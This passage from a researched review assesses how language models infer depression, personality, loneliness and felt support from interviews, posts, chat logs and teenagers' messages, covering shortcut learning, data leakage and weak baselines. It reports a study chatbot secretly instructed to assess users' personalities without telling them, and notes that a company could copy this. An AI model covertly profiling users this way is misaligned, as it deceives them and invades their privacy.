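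Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the questions were giving the answers away. They trained two kinds of model, each in one version that read only the participant's words and another that read only Ellie's. One was Longformer, a relative of BERT for long documents. The other was a graph network, which relies mainly on keywords. They tested all four on 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed people. The F1 scores in their table, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups, correspond to these numbers of errors:

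| Model | Reads only the participant | Reads only Ellie |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 (9 errors) | 0.84 (5 errors) |
| Graph network | 0.85 (5 errors) | 0.88 (4 errors) |

The models could therefore classify people at least as well without seeing anything those people had said. When Burdisso and colleagues flagged only the people whom both versions of the graph network had flagged, errors fell to three and F1 rose to 0.90, then the highest published score for text on this dataset.

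Ellie asks participants whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If they say yes, she asks whether they still go to therapy and, if not, why they stopped. A model can therefore infer the answer to the first question from her follow-ups alone. Most of the revealing words came from this part of the interview, after the halfway point. Longformer scored 0.84 when given only the second half of Ellie's prompts, the same as for the whole interview, but 0.60 when given only the first half.

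This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easy clue that works in its dataset instead of learning what the researchers intended. A past diagnosis is a good sign of present depression, and a doctor would use it too, but the participant disclosed it in answer to a direct question. A model that relies on Ellie's follow-up questions has no basis for a prediction when nobody asks them. A system that monitors chats with an assistant could learn a similar shortcut if it reads both sides, because the assistant may already have responded to signs of distress.

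*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso et al., 2026) found the same problem in two more datasets, including ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 depressed patients and 52 controls. The ANDROIDS interviewers were told to say as little as possible, yet Longformer reached an F1 of 0.98 from their words alone, compared with 0.79 from the participants' words. The graph network focused on prompts about family, work and how the past week had gone. It's less obvious than with Ellie why these should identify patients, but interviewers may phrase them differently when talking to someone who is clearly unwell.

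### Results that shrink on new people

The DAIC-WOZ scores above come from the development set, the 35 interviews that researchers use to choose between versions of a model. A version can win this contest partly by luck, so researchers are supposed to check the winner on a separate test set of 47 interviews. Watawana and colleagues did so:

| Model and input | F1, development set | F1, test set |
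|---|---|---|
| Longformer, participant | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer, interviewer | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Graph network, participant | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Graph network, interviewer | 0.88 | 0.62 |

The graph network's score fell 26 points from the development set to the test set in both versions. Using participants' words, it clearly outscored Longformer on the development set but scored lower on the test set, so choosing by development scores alone would have meant picking the wrong model. The shortcut also looks less dependable on the test set, where Ellie's words helped the graph network slightly but made Longformer much worse. With so few interviews, all these numbers are rough.

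Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, examined 66 papers that predict PHQ-8 scores from DAIC-WOZ, and only 20 gave results for a held-out test set. At least 28 of the 66 included the interviewer's words. At least six had a more basic fault called subject leakage, in which the same person appears in both the training and the evaluation data. This happens when researchers cut the interviews into short clips and divide the clips at random. A model can then identify a participant from clips in the training data and output the right score without learning anything about depression.

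Danylenko and Unold tested the effect of leakage in their own experiment and found that it made their model look much better. Without leakage, the text, audio and combined versions of the model all did worse than a rule that predicts the average score for everyone.

Published error figures can make a model seem better at detecting depression than it is. Papers on DAIC-WOZ usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between predicted and actual scores on the PHQ-8, a scale from 0 to 24. Errors of 4 or 5 points are common. Scores in the test set have a standard deviation of 6.5, so if they followed a normal distribution, guessing the average for everyone would give an error of about 5.2.

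### Depressed compared with whom?

Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of .61 across 15 models. They calculated the correlations from sensitivity and specificity, often in samples where about half the people were depressed, so the average isn't directly comparable with the correlations of .31 to .39 from Facebook. Results varied so much that Zhang and colleagues would expect the correlation in a new study to fall anywhere between .14 and .85.

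Models trained on clinicians' diagnoses averaged .69, and those trained on self-report scores averaged .50. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer diagnoses as labels, but I-talk research suggests another explanation. Several studies with diagnoses compared patients with healthy volunteers and left out everyone in between, such as people who are stressed, grieving or mildly depressed. Leaving these people out makes the two groups easier to tell apart, whatever the quality of the labels.

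Detecting depression is much harder when the comparison group has other psychiatric conditions. In a Korean study by Oh and colleagues (2024), included in Fisher and colleagues' table, a model recognised 96% of 60 patients with depression but also flagged 75% of 17 patients with other psychiatric illnesses as depressed. The test set was small, but a model that had learned to detect psychiatric illness in general would produce this pattern. In a 2023 Chinese study, ChatGPT was right 68% of the time when distinguishing 64 depressed patients from 75 anxious ones. Always answering "anxious" would have been right 54% of the time. Trained models may therefore have the same weakness as pronoun counts, which reflect many kinds of distress.

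### Do large language models do better?

The two meta-analyses differ on whether newer methods help. Fisher and colleagues found that classifiers based on transformers (the architecture behind BERT and ChatGPT) and traditional ones such as logistic regression both averaged 81% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that deep learning models did much better than simpler ones, with an average correlation of .73 compared with .49. They also found that models using embeddings, which are learned numerical representations of text, beat those using traditional features such as word counts.

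Neither comparison is fair, because the newer and older models mostly used data from different people. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, three of the five embedding models came from a single Thai study. Four of the five used clinicians' diagnoses and transcribed speech, both of which were associated with higher scores. Of the ten models with traditional features, only four used diagnoses and three used speech.

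Fisher and colleagues list several tests of large language models. The last column below shows the accuracy of a rule that flags nobody, where the table gives enough detail to calculate it.

| Model | Text | Criterion | Result | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned (2024) | 84 German interviews | PHQ-8 | accuracy 91%, F1 0.82 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned (2024) | 428 diary entries by 91 Koreans | PHQ-9 | accuracy 90%, F1 0.69 | 83% |
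| GPT-4, used directly (2024) | DAIC-WOZ interviews | PHQ-8 | F1 0.71 | – |
| EmoLLM with a knowledge graph (2024) | 524 Chinese interviews | Hamilton scales, rated by clinicians | accuracy 84%, F1 0.49 | 89% |
| qCammel-13B, used directly (2025) | 37 English interviews | diagnostic interview | accuracy 81%, AUC 0.88 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned (2025) | interviews with 50 Chinese patients | Hamilton depression scale | F1 0.61 | – |
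| Llama 3.1 for sentiment scores, then a traditional classifier (2025) | 373 Thai sentence-completion tests | PHQ-9 | accuracy 79% | 70% |

The German result, from Ohse and colleagues, is the most impressive of those that used a PHQ score as the criterion, but Fisher and colleagues list no validation method for it or for the Korean diaries. They required other models to be tested on people left out of the training data. They exempted large language models used directly, as in zero-shot judgement, because these rely on their general training and have no parameters fitted to the task. That reason doesn't apply to a fine-tuned model, which is trained further on labelled examples of the task. The original researchers may still have tested their models on people left out of the training data.

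The samples are also very small. With 37 people, an accuracy of 81% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The choice of which result to report can matter more than the choice of model. For the Korean diary study, both meta-analyses were meant to report the best model, but one lists a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 95%, while the other lists 93% and 76%.

On the same data, larger language models detect depression only slightly better than simpler methods, if at all. In *Head versus heart*, BERT reached a correlation of .31 with depression scores, compared with .28 for LIWC's word counts on the same posts. On DAIC-WOZ, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.71, well below the 0.83 to 0.85 that several research teams had reported for smaller trained models. Some of those higher figures may partly reflect Ellie's prompts or a development set that happened to favor the models.

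Sadeghi and colleagues (2024) predicted the PHQ-8 score itself by having GPT-3.5 describe each interview in the extended DAIC and answer 11 questions about it, then training a conventional model on the output. The mean absolute error was 3.86 points, compared with 4.02 for a much simpler network from 2019 on the same corpus. Kang and colleagues reached an error of 3.66 on the DAIC-WOZ test set by having a large language model summarise each interview for BERT to score, but Danylenko and Unold note that Kang's system also used the interviewer's words.

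These language models are all much less capable than the ones people use now, so the results can't show how well a current assistant would do. Better models may not help much if the text samples contain too little evidence of depression, which Fisher and colleagues suggest may be why simple and complex methods score alike. In that case, a system would gain more from months of someone's messages than from analyzing one conversation better.

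## Personality from posts, interviews and chat logs

The correlation between a model's personality ratings and people's questionnaire scores ranges from about zero to above .6. Much of that range seems to depend on whether somebody asked the writers about themselves. Personality ought to be easier to infer from text than depression, because traits last for years and researchers can therefore use everything a person has written, including old posts.

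### From student essays to Facebook posts

Researchers still test models on the student essays associated with James Pennebaker and Laura King's influential 1999 study of personality and writing style. The set contains 2,468 essays, according to *BIG5-CHAT* (2024), and labels each author as high or low on each Big Five trait based on a questionnaire. These labels are crude, because a student just above the cutoff for extraversion gets the same label as the most outgoing student in the class.

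In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (2015), Gregory Park and colleagues trained models on posts by Facebook users who had also filled in a personality questionnaire.

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave people's Facebook status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the models then behind ChatGPT, and asked for Big Five scores without training the models for the task. Anyone with a chatbot and someone's posts could now do the same. The models' scores correlated with the users' own questionnaire scores at .29 on average, with a range of .22 to .33. Peters and Matz consider this about as accurate as models trained for the purpose. At r = .29, the scores would put two people in the correct order on a trait 59% of the time, so they are a weak guide to any one user's personality.

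Other text gives similar results. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports that Piastra and Catellani found correlations of about .25 to .40 when they used GPT-4 to judge personality from written text. GPT-4's stated confidence in each judgement was a poor guide to its accuracy, which makes it hard to separate the accurate judgements from the inaccurate ones.

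Models can give very simple reasons for their ratings. In *LEX-EC* (2026), a model rated extraversion from posts in which people introduced themselves to a class. It gave a high rating to a software engineer who liked to "play sports and hang out with friends/family". It gave a low rating to someone who wrote only about work, a degree and previous courses, because it found no "social or outgoing language". Both ratings were correct, but the second writer might just have assumed that classmates wanted to hear about their studies. A model that treats not mentioning friends as a sign of introversion will misjudge extraverts in text where friends would never come up.

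### One chatbot, three instructions

Facebook users choose what to post, whereas a chatbot can ask questions. To measure how much this helps, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a chatbot based on GPT-4. They randomly assigned people to three versions of it, which differed only in their hidden instructions:

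- The assessment version had to hold a natural conversation and rate the user's Big Five traits, without ever letting the user know.
- The acquaintance version had to get to know the user as if they were meeting for the first time.
- The assistant version received only the common default, "You are a helpful assistant."

Peters and colleagues also told half the users to talk as they would with someone they had just met, and the other half to use the chatbot as they normally would. Afterwards, GPT-4 read each transcript three times and rated the user from 1 to 5 on each trait. Peters and colleagues compared the average of the three ratings with the user's score on the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the Big Five Inventory.

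The table shows the correlation for each trait, averaged over the two groups of users:

| Trait | Assessment | Acquaintance | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .41 | .24 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness | .35 | .15 | .03 |
| Extraversion | .54 | .19 | .09 |
| Agreeableness | .36 | .27 | .20 |
| Neuroticism | .55 | .24 | .16 |
| Average | .44 | .22 | .12 |

At its average accuracy, the assessment version of the chatbot has a 65% chance of correctly ordering two people, compared with 57% for the acquaintance version and 54% for the assistant version. The instructions to users made no significant difference. People who used the assessment version however they liked revealed as much as those who set out to have a conversation, presumably because the chatbot steered both groups towards personal topics.

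The assistant version is closest to everyday use, but there is limited evidence that it revealed users' personalities. Peters and colleagues calculated ten correlations for it, one for each trait in each group of users, and only one had a two-sided 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Nine of the ten were positive, though, so there is probably a weak signal. The participants were trying out a chatbot for a study, and Peters and colleagues point out that people with a genuine need might say more about their lives.

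Users rated the conversations with covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as those with the acquaintance version, and more natural than those with the assistant. A company that wanted to match its messages to people's personalities could nearly quadruple the correlation by changing a few lines of hidden instructions, and its users might enjoy the chat more.

GPT-4 was much worse at estimating people's scores than at ranking them. On average, it rated people lower than they rated themselves on all five traits, by about 0.4 points for openness and 1.6 points for neuroticism. Correlations don't reflect this kind of error, because lowering every rating by the same amount leaves them unchanged. The error wouldn't affect a company that ranks its users, but it would affect an assistant that is gentle with users it rates above 3 for neuroticism.

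Matšenas and colleagues directed the conversation more than Peters and colleagues did. Their participants had 20 short chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, each starting from a question aimed at one trait. One extraversion question was whether the person would rather spend time alone or call a friend after a long and exhausting day. A second model then read all 20 chats and scored the person. Correlations between its scores and those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. These figures are very imprecise because the study had only 33 participants. The 95% interval for the extraversion correlation runs from about .30 to .77.

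Someone who answers that they would call a friend has nearly answered an item on a personality questionnaire. High correlations from this sort of chat mostly reflect what people disclose, so they provide little evidence of what a model could infer from a conversation on another topic.

### Spoken thoughts and video diaries

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got strong results without asking people about their personalities. They used two sets of recordings, one of people saying whatever came into their minds and the other of short daily video diaries. The recordings came from more than 160 people, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*. Seven commercial language models processed what each person had said and answered personality questions as that person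 would.

The models' scores agreed with self-reports at least about as well as several established benchmarks, including ratings by other people and predictions by purpose-built models. The seven models varied in accuracy, but the average of their scores agreed with self-reports best. The scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. This is useful evidence because a model could match a personality questionnaire without predicting anything else about the person.

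The main weakness is the small sample. Wright and colleagues had 160 people in two groups. A correlation of .40 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .26 to .52 if all 160 were in a single group, and a wider one within each group.

### Long interviews, weak correlations

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used a much larger sample and found far weaker correlations. The sample was 555 American adults who had been interviewed for studies of how people adjust to difficult events, such as illness or stress at work. The interviewers asked five main scripted questions, about the person's day, a recent difficult experience, how they coped, a negative event and a positive one. In the same session, participants filled in the BFI-10, which measures each Big Five trait with two items, and 518 had complete scores.

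Zhu and colleagues gave the transcripts to GPT-4.1 Mini and to 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama and DeepSeek. The highest correlation for any of the ten items was .27, for "tends to be lazy". The highest for any trait was .25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded .15 on the other four traits. For "is outgoing, sociable", all three models' correlations were slightly below zero. Asking the models to reason step by step before rating didn't make them more accurate.

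Zhu and colleagues think laziness had the best result because people often state it directly, for example by saying that they procrastinate. If so, even that result relied partly on people disclosing the trait.

The models' repeated ratings agreed far better with one another than with the questionnaire. Zhu and colleagues ran another small model, GPT-4o Mini, three times on 50 of the interviews and calculated intraclass correlations, which measure agreement and equal 1 when it is perfect. These ranged from .81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness. These figures are for the average of the three runs, which is steadier than a single run. The single-run figures are about .59 for agreeableness and still 1.00 for conscientiousness.

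A model can give the same conscientiousness rating every time, but the best correlation any model achieved with people's own scores was .25. Developers therefore can't validate a personality rating by asking the model again, because it may repeat the same wrong answer.

The study may contain a mistake that made the models look slightly worse. The prompt describes the fifth item as "has few artistic interests", but the table of results describes it as "is full of energy". Llama's correlation on this item was −.18, which is about four standard errors below zero with 518 people, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the model's guesses about one statement with people's answers to a different one could produce such a result. But this would not explain why the models also failed on sociability, where the two descriptions match.

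### What people's own ChatGPT logs reveal

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from the ChatGPT logs of 668 people. Unlike interviews and paid chats, these logs show how people use an assistant on their own initiative. The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom and also took a standard personality test (Desmarais, 2026, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*). Cögendez and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict which of three levels each user belonged to on each trait.

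Desmarais reports accuracy of up to 61%. As with depression, that means little without the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common level. If users were split evenly across the three levels, the baseline would be 33%. If 55% of them were in the middle level, the model would beat the baseline by only six points. The baseline can also differ between traits, so a single figure of 61% can't show how much the model learned.

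Cögendez and colleagues say only that accuracy was better than random "in multiple cases". Their example is extraversion, where accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline. This is a relative improvement, so it would raise a baseline of 33% to 48%, not 77%. If no accuracy in the study exceeded 61%, the baseline for this result was at most 42% and the gain at most 19 percentage points.

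The result for extraversion is still quite strong. With three equal levels and normally distributed scores, an accuracy of 48% corresponds to a correlation of about .47. That is similar to GPT-4's .54 for extraversion when it was probing for personality, and far above its .09 when it was acting as a helpful assistant. Users who ask for relationship advice volunteer the kind of information that the assessment chatbot had to ask for. But Cögendez and colleagues tested several topics and five traits, so the result for the combination they highlight is probably partly due to luck.

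News reports differ on which traits the model predicted best. Desmarais lists agreeableness and emotional stability, and says conscientiousness was the hardest to predict. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism. Neuroticism is the opposite end of emotional stability, so the reports differ only on agreeableness and extraversion. They may be based on different measures of performance. If most users rate themselves as agreeable, a model can predict agreeableness very accurately without learning much. Its accuracy on extraversion could be lower but exceed the baseline for that trait by more.

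RBC-Ukraine also reports that conversations about religion revealed conscientiousness. According to both reports, predictions improved with longer chat histories, so an assistant that stores its users' conversations can predict personality better than one that has only a single chat.

Demographic facts seem easier to infer from such logs than personality. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) removed messages that stated such facts outright from 1,057 ChatGPT histories, then inferred country and gender from the remaining text with F1 scores of .86 and .76. Both scores were well above the majority-class baselines.

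### Why the results disagree

Peters and colleagues found an average correlation of .44 when their chatbot probed for personality, while Zhu and colleagues found no correlation above .25 for any trait. The studies differ in many ways, and the effects of some of these differences can be estimated.

The questionnaires explain a little of the difference in results. The BFI-10 has two items per trait and the BFI-2 has twelve, so the BFI-10 is probably noisier. If their reliabilities are .60 and .85, the formula given earlier implies that using the BFI-10 instead of the BFI-2 would multiply a correlation by √(.60/.85), or .84. This would lower the .44 to .37, which is still well above any correlation Zhu and colleagues found.

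The length of the text can't be the reason, because Zhu and colleagues' transcripts averaged 2,955 words, probably several times what most people type in 15 chat messages. They also tested length directly. With only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below .06. With the first 1,000 words, the correlations rose to about .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness, but the full transcripts did no better. More words about the same few events may not add much. The longer histories in the ChatGPT study probably helped because they covered more days and more topics.

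Newer models don't explain the gap either. Peters and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and Zhu and colleagues used small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025. All of them are much weaker than the assistants people use now. A stronger model might pick up clues that these missed, but it can't recover information that isn't in the text.

Wright and colleagues did best by averaging several models, which removes errors that the models don't share. If k models each correlate with self-reports at r, and their ratings correlate with one another at c, the average correlates with self-reports at

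r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If seven models each had an r of .25, and the correlation between their estimates (c) were .70, their average would correlate at .29. Adding more models of the same kind would never raise this above .30, because the errors they share would remain. Averaging is worth doing, but it could not have raised the results of Zhu and colleagues to the level of those of Peters and colleagues.

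The best-supported explanation is what people talked about. Peters and colleagues randomly assigned people to three conditions that used the same model, questionnaire and number of messages. Changing only the chatbot's instructions raised the average correlation from .12 to .44.

Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found the same effect in written answers. Scores agreed better with self-reports when the writing prompt was designed to bring out a particular trait than when it was generic. Chawota and colleagues attributed this to the answers to trait-specific prompts, which contained more information relevant to the trait.

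This explanation doesn't account for the results of Wright and colleagues, who also didn't ask about traits but whose models did well. This may be because their participants could talk about anything, or recorded themselves on several days, and so had many chances to reveal their habits and preoccupations. Participants in the interviews by Zhu and colleagues mostly had to describe hard times, and a firefighter's account of a dangerous fire may reveal more about the fire than about the firefighter's personality. Similarly, in depression research, whether students' stories were sad or happy affected their pronouns much more than their symptoms did. But the samples of Wright and colleagues were small, and their correlations might shrink in a larger study.

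Accuracy also depends on training. When Chawota and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the same kind of answers, fine-tuned language models did best and zero-shot ratings by a large language model did worst, though all the methods had some validity. Wright and colleagues found that zero-shot scores matched or beat purpose-built models, but their benchmarks came from earlier work, and many purpose-built models are older and simpler than a fine-tuned large language model, which may explain the different result. A company that has questionnaire scores for some of its users could therefore probably fine-tune a model on them and infer personality more accurately than the zero-shot figures suggest.

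Chawota and colleagues also trained models to predict direct evaluations of the written answers instead of the writers' questionnaire scores. The predictions correlated with the evaluations at .83 on average, so models can evidently learn to judge what a text conveys about its author. The harder problem is that this may be quite different from what the author would say on a questionnaire.

### Friends and strangers as judges

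According to Mõttus, people's ratings of their own personality correlate at about .50 with ratings by someone who knows them well. GPT-4 came close to this after 15 messages when it probed for personality, and slightly exceeded it for extraversion and neuroticism. When it acted as a helpful assistant, the correlation was only .12.

The University of Michigan's press release goes further. It suggests that AI may understand people better than their close friends and family do, and says that the models' scores often matched self-ratings better than friends' or relatives' ratings did. But it also says that the study "did not test how well AI compares with judgments from friends or family". Both statements can be true only if the comparison is with friends' ratings from other studies, which involved different people and perhaps different questionnaires. A direct test would require friends' ratings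 of the same people whose words the models read.

Self-reports would be a biased standard for comparing a model's personality ratings with a friend's, because people may present themselves the same way on a questionnaire as in the diary the model reads. If someone seems well organised in both, a friend who has often seen them arrive late may rightly disagree. To show that the model's ratings are more accurate than the friend's, a researcher would need a criterion that doesn't come from the person's own account, such as records of how often they arrive late.

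It would also be fairer to compare models with strangers who have read the same text. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a study, published in November 2026, in which psychologists at Mainz did this. They asked 70 people to write about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress, then had ten humans and six chatbots judge the writers' personalities. Both groups could draw some conclusions about personality from the texts, but the chatbots tended to rate the writers as more open and higher in self-esteem than the humans did.

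GPT-4, by contrast, rated people's openness lower than they rated it themselves. The two findings are compatible because one compares chatbots with readers and the other compares a chatbot with the writers. But they show that a rating of 4 out of 5 for openness has no fixed meaning. Before using such ratings to describe individuals, a developer would have to calibrate each model against questionnaire scores from the people it will judge, using the kind of text it will read.

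## Loneliness, felt support and attachment

Loneliness, felt support and attachment depend on how people experience their relationships, which a message rarely reveals unless the writer describes it. Extraversion, by contrast, often shows in what people do, such as going to parties or ringing their friends. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, gave language models a month of teenagers' private messages. The models had some success predicting which teenagers reported insults, exclusion or discrimination, but none predicting which ones felt supported or felt they belonged.

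### What a message can show

Suppose a friend writes "Call me any time, I mean it" to someone going through a break-up. The message shows that the friend offered support, but not whether the recipient believed the offer or found it helpful. Research that Ding and colleagues cite found that the support people receive and the support they feel they can count on are related but different, and that people sometimes don't notice supportive acts.

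*From verbal fluency to naturalistic speech* (Veiga de Araújo, Pereira and Soares, 2026), a review of 34 studies of older adults, distinguishes loneliness from social isolation. Isolation is a lack of contacts, which an outsider could count, while loneliness is a person's own sense that their relationships fall short of what they need. The two correlate only moderately, because some people with many contacts are lonely and some with few are content. A chat log may show how often someone mentions friends, but to infer loneliness from it, a model has to guess how much company that person wants.

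Attachment anxiety is even harder to infer because it is a lasting tendency. The user who wanted to sound less needy may only have been worried about one boyfriend that afternoon.

### Predicting questionnaires from private messages

The 80 adolescents in Ding's study donated their Instagram direct messages and filled in eight questionnaires about the past month. They came from a larger American study of depression and suicide risk among 12- to 18-year-olds, which recruited extra participants at high risk of suicide. Their archives held about 2.4 million messages, but the models used only those from the 30 days the questionnaires covered.

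Ding and colleagues used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they could keep the messages on their own secure computers. The models had to predict each adolescent's average score on each questionnaire without training on other adolescents' answers.

A month of messages is a lot of text, so the models first had to find the relevant parts. One method searched for passages that resembled the questionnaire's wording, but teenagers don't write to each other that way. In an improved version, a model first drafted phrases that might occur in everyday messages, such as phrases about going to bed and still being awake at a certain hour, and the search looked for those. The model then read up to 24 passages of about 1,300 characters each and predicted the score. It did this five times, and Ding and colleagues took the median.

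The table gives the results for the improved search. Closeness is 100% minus the average error, where error is a percentage of the scale's full range. The last column compares the standard deviation of the predictions with that of the real scores.

| Questionnaire | Correlation | Closeness | Spread of predictions ÷ spread of real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about mental health | .38 | 82.0% | .92 |
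| Discrimination | .31 | 87.2% | .95 |
| Bad experiences with peers | .27 | 91.6% | 1.10 |
| Sleep disturbance from social media | .05 | 73.9% | .74 |
| Belonging | .05 | 76.1% | .50 |
| Comparing oneself with others | −.14 | 83.3% | .45 |
| Support | −.22 | 69.4% | .58 |
| Problematic internet use | −.23 | 74.0% | .55 |

The top three questionnaires ask about things that can happen in the messages themselves, such as an insult or a conversation about self-harm. Even for these questionnaires, accuracy is modest. At r = .38, a model would rank two adolescents correctly 62% of the time, and with 80 people the 95% interval for r is about .18 to .55.

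For the other five questionnaires, the results did not show that the models could tell adolescents apart. Ding and colleagues also tried a second improved method, in which the model condensed up to 25 conversations into structured notes before making predictions. Across both methods, the correlations for these five questionnaires ranged from −.23 to .06. In a sample this small, a correlation between about −.22 and .22 is compatible with a true correlation of zero.

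Ding and colleagues conclude that the models did better when the target was observable and worse when it depended on the adolescent's perception. The results broadly fit this conclusion, with two partial exceptions. The models did relatively well on the discrimination questionnaire, although it measures *perceived* discrimination, which is partly a matter of interpretation. They did badly on the sleep questionnaire, although one of its two questions is about a behaviour, using social media in the hour before sleep. Instagram messages are only part of what a teenager does on a phone at night, and the time of the last message doesn't show when its author went to bed. A model can therefore fail because the messages lack the relevant evidence, as well as because an experience is private.

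### Support offered and support felt

To find out what went wrong, Ding and colleagues examined 204 samples of the models' written reasoning, half from predictions with small errors and half from those with large errors. This reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer, but the mistakes in it are informative.

On the support questionnaire, the models most often used offers of emotional support as evidence. In one case, a model cited friends listening, replying kindly and offering practical help as direct evidence that an adolescent would report a lot of support. It predicted a score of 3.8, but the actual score was 0. On the belonging questionnaire, another model treated affectionate emojis and shared activities as proof of closeness and predicted the maximum of 7 for someone who scored 2.

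Models also made the opposite mistake. One dismissed several supportive exchanges because they seemed casual or the adolescent was the one giving support, and predicted 0 for someone who scored 3.2. Another looked for messages that linked anxiety to social media use, found none, and predicted 0 for problematic internet use in an adolescent who scored 3.33. Few teenagers would tell their friends that Instagram makes them anxious, so the lack of such a message is weak evidence that it doesn't.

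The negative correlation for support might arise because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a person may get more supportive messages when they need more help. An adolescent in crisis may receive many kind messages and still feel alone, while a contented one receives mostly jokes. If this is common, a model that counts kind words will rank people's felt support in reverse order. But a correlation of −.22 in a sample of 79 is too uncertain to show that it is common.

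Some of the error may also come from the questionnaire answers. Ding and colleagues describe the support scale as covering supportive interactions that the adolescent *received* on social media, including help and listening, which are closer to events than to feelings. An adolescent who scored 0 in a month when friends were offering help may not have noticed the offers, or may have been too low to remember them. On talk about mental health, a model predicted 3.5 for someone who scored 0. The questionnaire covers talk about both the adolescent's own troubles and those of friends, and the model had found messages in which the adolescent responded to friends' disclosures. If it interpreted those messages correctly, the score should have been above 0, although Ding and colleagues attribute the error to the model lumping the two kinds of talk together.

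Ding and colleagues accept that self-reports can be wrong, but argue that a questionnaire about whether support felt available is partly measuring the person's own view. This argument is convincing for belonging, but weaker for a scale about what friends did.

### Close scores that don't tell people apart

The models' predictions for social comparison were 83.3% close to the real scores but correlated with them at −.14. Both can be true, as in an invented example where three adolescents score 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model predicts 52, 50 and 48. Its errors are 22, 0 and 22 points, an average of about 15, so its predictions are about 85% close. But it ranks the three in reverse order, so the correlation is −1.

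When most people score near the middle, a model can get a good closeness figure by predicting a score near the middle for everyone. The models in Ding's study did roughly this. Their predictions for social comparison had less than half the spread of the real scores.

The improved search raised closeness on social comparison from 79.9% to 83.3%, but the spread of the predictions fell from 69% to 45% of the real spread, and the correlation went from .11 to −.14. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so the search probably didn't destroy any real ability to tell adolescents apart. But a developer who looked only at closeness would have recorded an improvement in a system that lacked this ability.

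The models' predictions were closest to adolescents' scores for bad experiences with peers, placing 90% of adolescents in the correct quarter of the scale, but the correlation was only .27. Most of these adolescents probably reported few such experiences, in which case predicting a low score for everyone would also have been accurate. Accuracy alone has the same weakness as a measure of depression screening.

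When GPT-4 probed users to infer their personality, it ranked them fairly well but rated them much too low on neuroticism. Researchers therefore need to report both how close a model's estimates are to users' measured scores and how well the two correlate, because a model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

### Would a better model do better?

The ten models had between 8 and 120 billion parameters, and all were much less capable than the best systems of late 2026. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes about who was supporting whom, and might not treat silence as a "no". Those improvements could raise the correlations for support and belonging above zero.

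Ding and colleagues think this has a limit, because no model can recover a feeling that the messages don't express. One of their comparisons partly supports that view. In the simplest version of the note-taking method, the models received all of an adolescent's messages from the month, in batches, with no search that could miss something. The correlations were −.06 for support and −.05 for belonging. But weak models may handle that much text badly, which could also explain the low correlations.

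The results may also not carry over to chatbots. These were messages between friends, and the adolescents wrote only 32% of the messages in their archives. Someone who would never tell their friends "none of you really check on me" might well say it to an assistant, which then wouldn't need to infer it. But a user who only wants help with chemistry homework will reveal even less about their friendships than these messages did.

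Ding and colleagues suggest that a system could point out that friends had offered help and ask how that felt, instead of concluding that the person feels supported. They haven't tested this.

### Studies that rely on the word "lonely"

Some of the best-known results on loneliness in text aren't about measured loneliness. Guntuku, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Studying expressions of loneliness in individuals using twitter*, identified 6,202 users in Pennsylvania who had posted the word "lonely" or "alone" at least five times. They matched each one by age, gender and period of activity with a user who had never posted either word. They then deleted the posts containing those words and trained a model on the remaining posts, which distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.86.

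That is higher than the 0.69 for predicting depression diagnoses from Facebook posts, but the target was much easier, because the model was predicting who uses certain words on Twitter. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts and judged that 76% expressed real loneliness. The rest were jokes, metaphors or remarks about something else. The comparison group must also have included lonely people who didn't tweet about it, since about 17% of American adults report being lonely. The study also left out users who had posted the words only a few times, which makes the groups easier to separate.

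Other studies use similar proxy labels. *Understanding Loneliness Through Analysis of Twitter and Reddit Data* collected tweets that contained words such as "lonely" and "isolated". For *Analyzing Trends of Loneliness Through Large-Scale Analysis of Social Media Postings*, Mazuz and Yom-Tov (2020) took 236 posts from a Reddit forum about loneliness and had crowdworkers fill in a short UCLA loneliness questionnaire as if they had written each post. A model trained on those answers therefore learns to predict how lonely a post sounds to a stranger.

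### Two answers from the same person

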